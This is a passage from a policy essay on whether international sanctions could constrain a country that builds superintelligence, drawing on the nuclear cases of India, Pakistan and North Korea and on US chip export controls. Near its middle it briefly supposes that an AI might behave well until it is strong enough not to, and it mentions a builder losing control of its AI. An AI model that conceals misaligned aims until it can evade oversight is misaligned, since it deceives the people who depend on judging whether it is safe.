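But the controls show how exporters and allies can weaken a restriction. The government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule after industry and foreign partners protested, and took another 18 months to repeal most of it. In 1998 the pressure for relief came from exporters. When the government eased controls on the H20 and H200 in 2025, it also arranged to take a share of the sales, which gave it its own reason to let them continue. A government that took a share of the trade in a rival's superintelligence would have the same reason to lift its sanctions.

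The leverage from sanctions also depends on how the target responds. India responded to the ban on nuclear trade by developing its own technology, but it still wanted foreign uranium. After Washington agreed to license the H20 chip again, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying it, partly to help China's own chipmakers. If China no longer wants American chips, the United States will have less to withhold in a later dispute.

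Despite the reversals, the main restrictions have lasted four years, compared with about six months for the main economic sanctions on India and Pakistan. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls. Drezner's theory predicts this, because the United States expects more disputes with China, a rival, than it did with India, which was becoming a partner. An AI breakthrough in China would therefore probably bring longer-lasting American penalties than one in Britain or Japan, but by the same theory those penalties would be less likely to change anything.

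### Why the world might accept it

If other governments do nothing, the builder of a breakthrough keeps what it has, while opposing it requires them to agree on measures that would also hurt them. With AI, there might not be a particular day when governments had to decide, because each new model would be only somewhat better than the last.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) helps gauge how much the losers would mind. If advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world. It would win more proxy wars, and if the United States lost the race, it might no longer be able to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. Goldstein and Salib think it quite possible that deterrence would survive, partly because nuclear weapons are old, simple machines that nobody can hack over a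 network, and because submarines are hard to find in a noisy ocean.

If the AI does break nuclear deterrence, one country could dictate terms to all the others. Goldstein and Salib expect governments to take great risks to prevent this, such as building systems that launch missiles automatically. But once one country had that power, the others would be unable to punish it.

Together, these two outcomes make a strong case that other governments would accept an AI breakthrough. Either it is tolerable and they live with it, as they did with India's bomb, or it is intolerable and they are too weak to object. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support the first possibility. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, and note that if it couldn't, the others might catch up in time.

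The argument leaves out the period between the two. For some months a builder might be far enough ahead to frighten its rivals but not far enough to disarm them. Those rivals would still have their nuclear weapons and could threaten the builder's economy or data centres. With an American lead of about seven months, that period could be short, but a severe crisis can develop quickly. Governments would be choosing between force and acceptance, and sanctions would work too slowly to affect the result.

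### Why the world might not accept it

The opposite argument is that governments would fear an AI breakthrough more than they feared an Indian bomb. Most governments could live with an Indian bomb, so they never had very strong reasons to punish India. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers would see a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a threat to their survival. If the rival controlled the AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger.

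In the invented table for the sender's inequality, the arrival of a shared enemy left sanctions worth only 30 points against 70. If reversal were worth 1,000 points to the sender instead of 100, a 5 per cent chance of it would be worth 50. Adding the 25 points for warning others would bring the total to 75, so the sender would continue. Fear would also reduce the collective-action problem, because each government would be protecting itself and would have less reason to leave the punishing to others.

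*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, goes further. It argues that leaders who understood the danger would sincerely enforce a ban, by war if necessary, because nobody wants to die. It adds that even a leader who did not understand the danger would hesitate to defy an alliance that included the United States, China and Russia. It cites as a precedent the American strike on Iran in June 2025, which aimed to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons.

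That strike is good evidence that governments will use force to stop a dangerous project, but Iran had no bomb. No government has ever bombed a country to remove a finished nuclear arsenal, and nobody attacked North Korea after it tested a bomb. The precedent supports the plans for sabotage much better than the idea of punishment after success.

The website also counts eighty years of managing nuclear weapons as a success because no nuclear war has followed, but the number of nuclear states rose from one to nine in that time. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, as some people believe, the same record with AI would be a complete failure.

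The outcome depends on what leaders believe, as the website acknowledges. When the bureau announced its chip rule in November 2026, it called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" and promised to promote American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. The US government evidently saw superintelligence as an advantage to protect. Its view would have to change a great deal before it punished anyone, including its own companies, just for building one.

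Fear might also fade after a breakthrough. Suppose a country builds superintelligence and a year later nothing terrible has happened. The country would cite this as proof that its AI was safe, and governments that wanted to trade would be glad to agree. They could be wrong, since an AI might behave well until it was strong enough not to. But the most frightening predictions would seem much less convincing just when governments were deciding whether to renew their sanctions.

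The best reason to expect lasting resistance to an AI breakthrough is that its builder would go on training better systems, in data centres that need power and chips. Countries imposing sanctions would therefore still have something to prevent, and cutting off chips would still hurt the builder. This makes the case more like the American chip controls, which have lasted, than like the sanctions of 1998.

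### Objections to nuclear analogies

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons think the two have too little in common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past and collected the main objections. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. AI is also changing quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

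Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. People can borrow terms for rivalry and deterrence from the nuclear past, use it to discuss bold proposals that might otherwise sound absurd, and learn from it what has failed. Even a difference between the two fields can be a lesson if it shows that a policy that worked for uranium would not work for software.

Her reply is convincing for the study of sanctions, which uses the nuclear cases mainly as a warning. It would be much less convincing if someone used the same cases to predict how long sanctions on an AI power would last. Most of the differences she lists would also make penalties weaker than in the nuclear cases. AI's wide usefulness would attract more eager buyers, software that is hard to detect would make violations easier to deny, and disagreement about the danger would make it harder to assemble a coalition.

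One of the works she reviews, by Boudreaux and others in 2025, raises a problem of fairness. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed likely to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If so, governments may not agree on penalties for AI until at least two have something like superintelligence. The penalties would then fall on the latecomers, as they did in the nuclear cases.

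There are also too few historical examples to generalise from, as Zaidi and Dafoe, two other scholars in the review, point out. The cases of India, Pakistan and North Korea are not independent of each other, since Pakistan tested in response to India and Khan's network linked Pakistan's programme to North Korea's. The United States also led the punishment each time. A coalition led by China, or one that tried to punish the United States, might behave quite differently, in ways these cases can't show.
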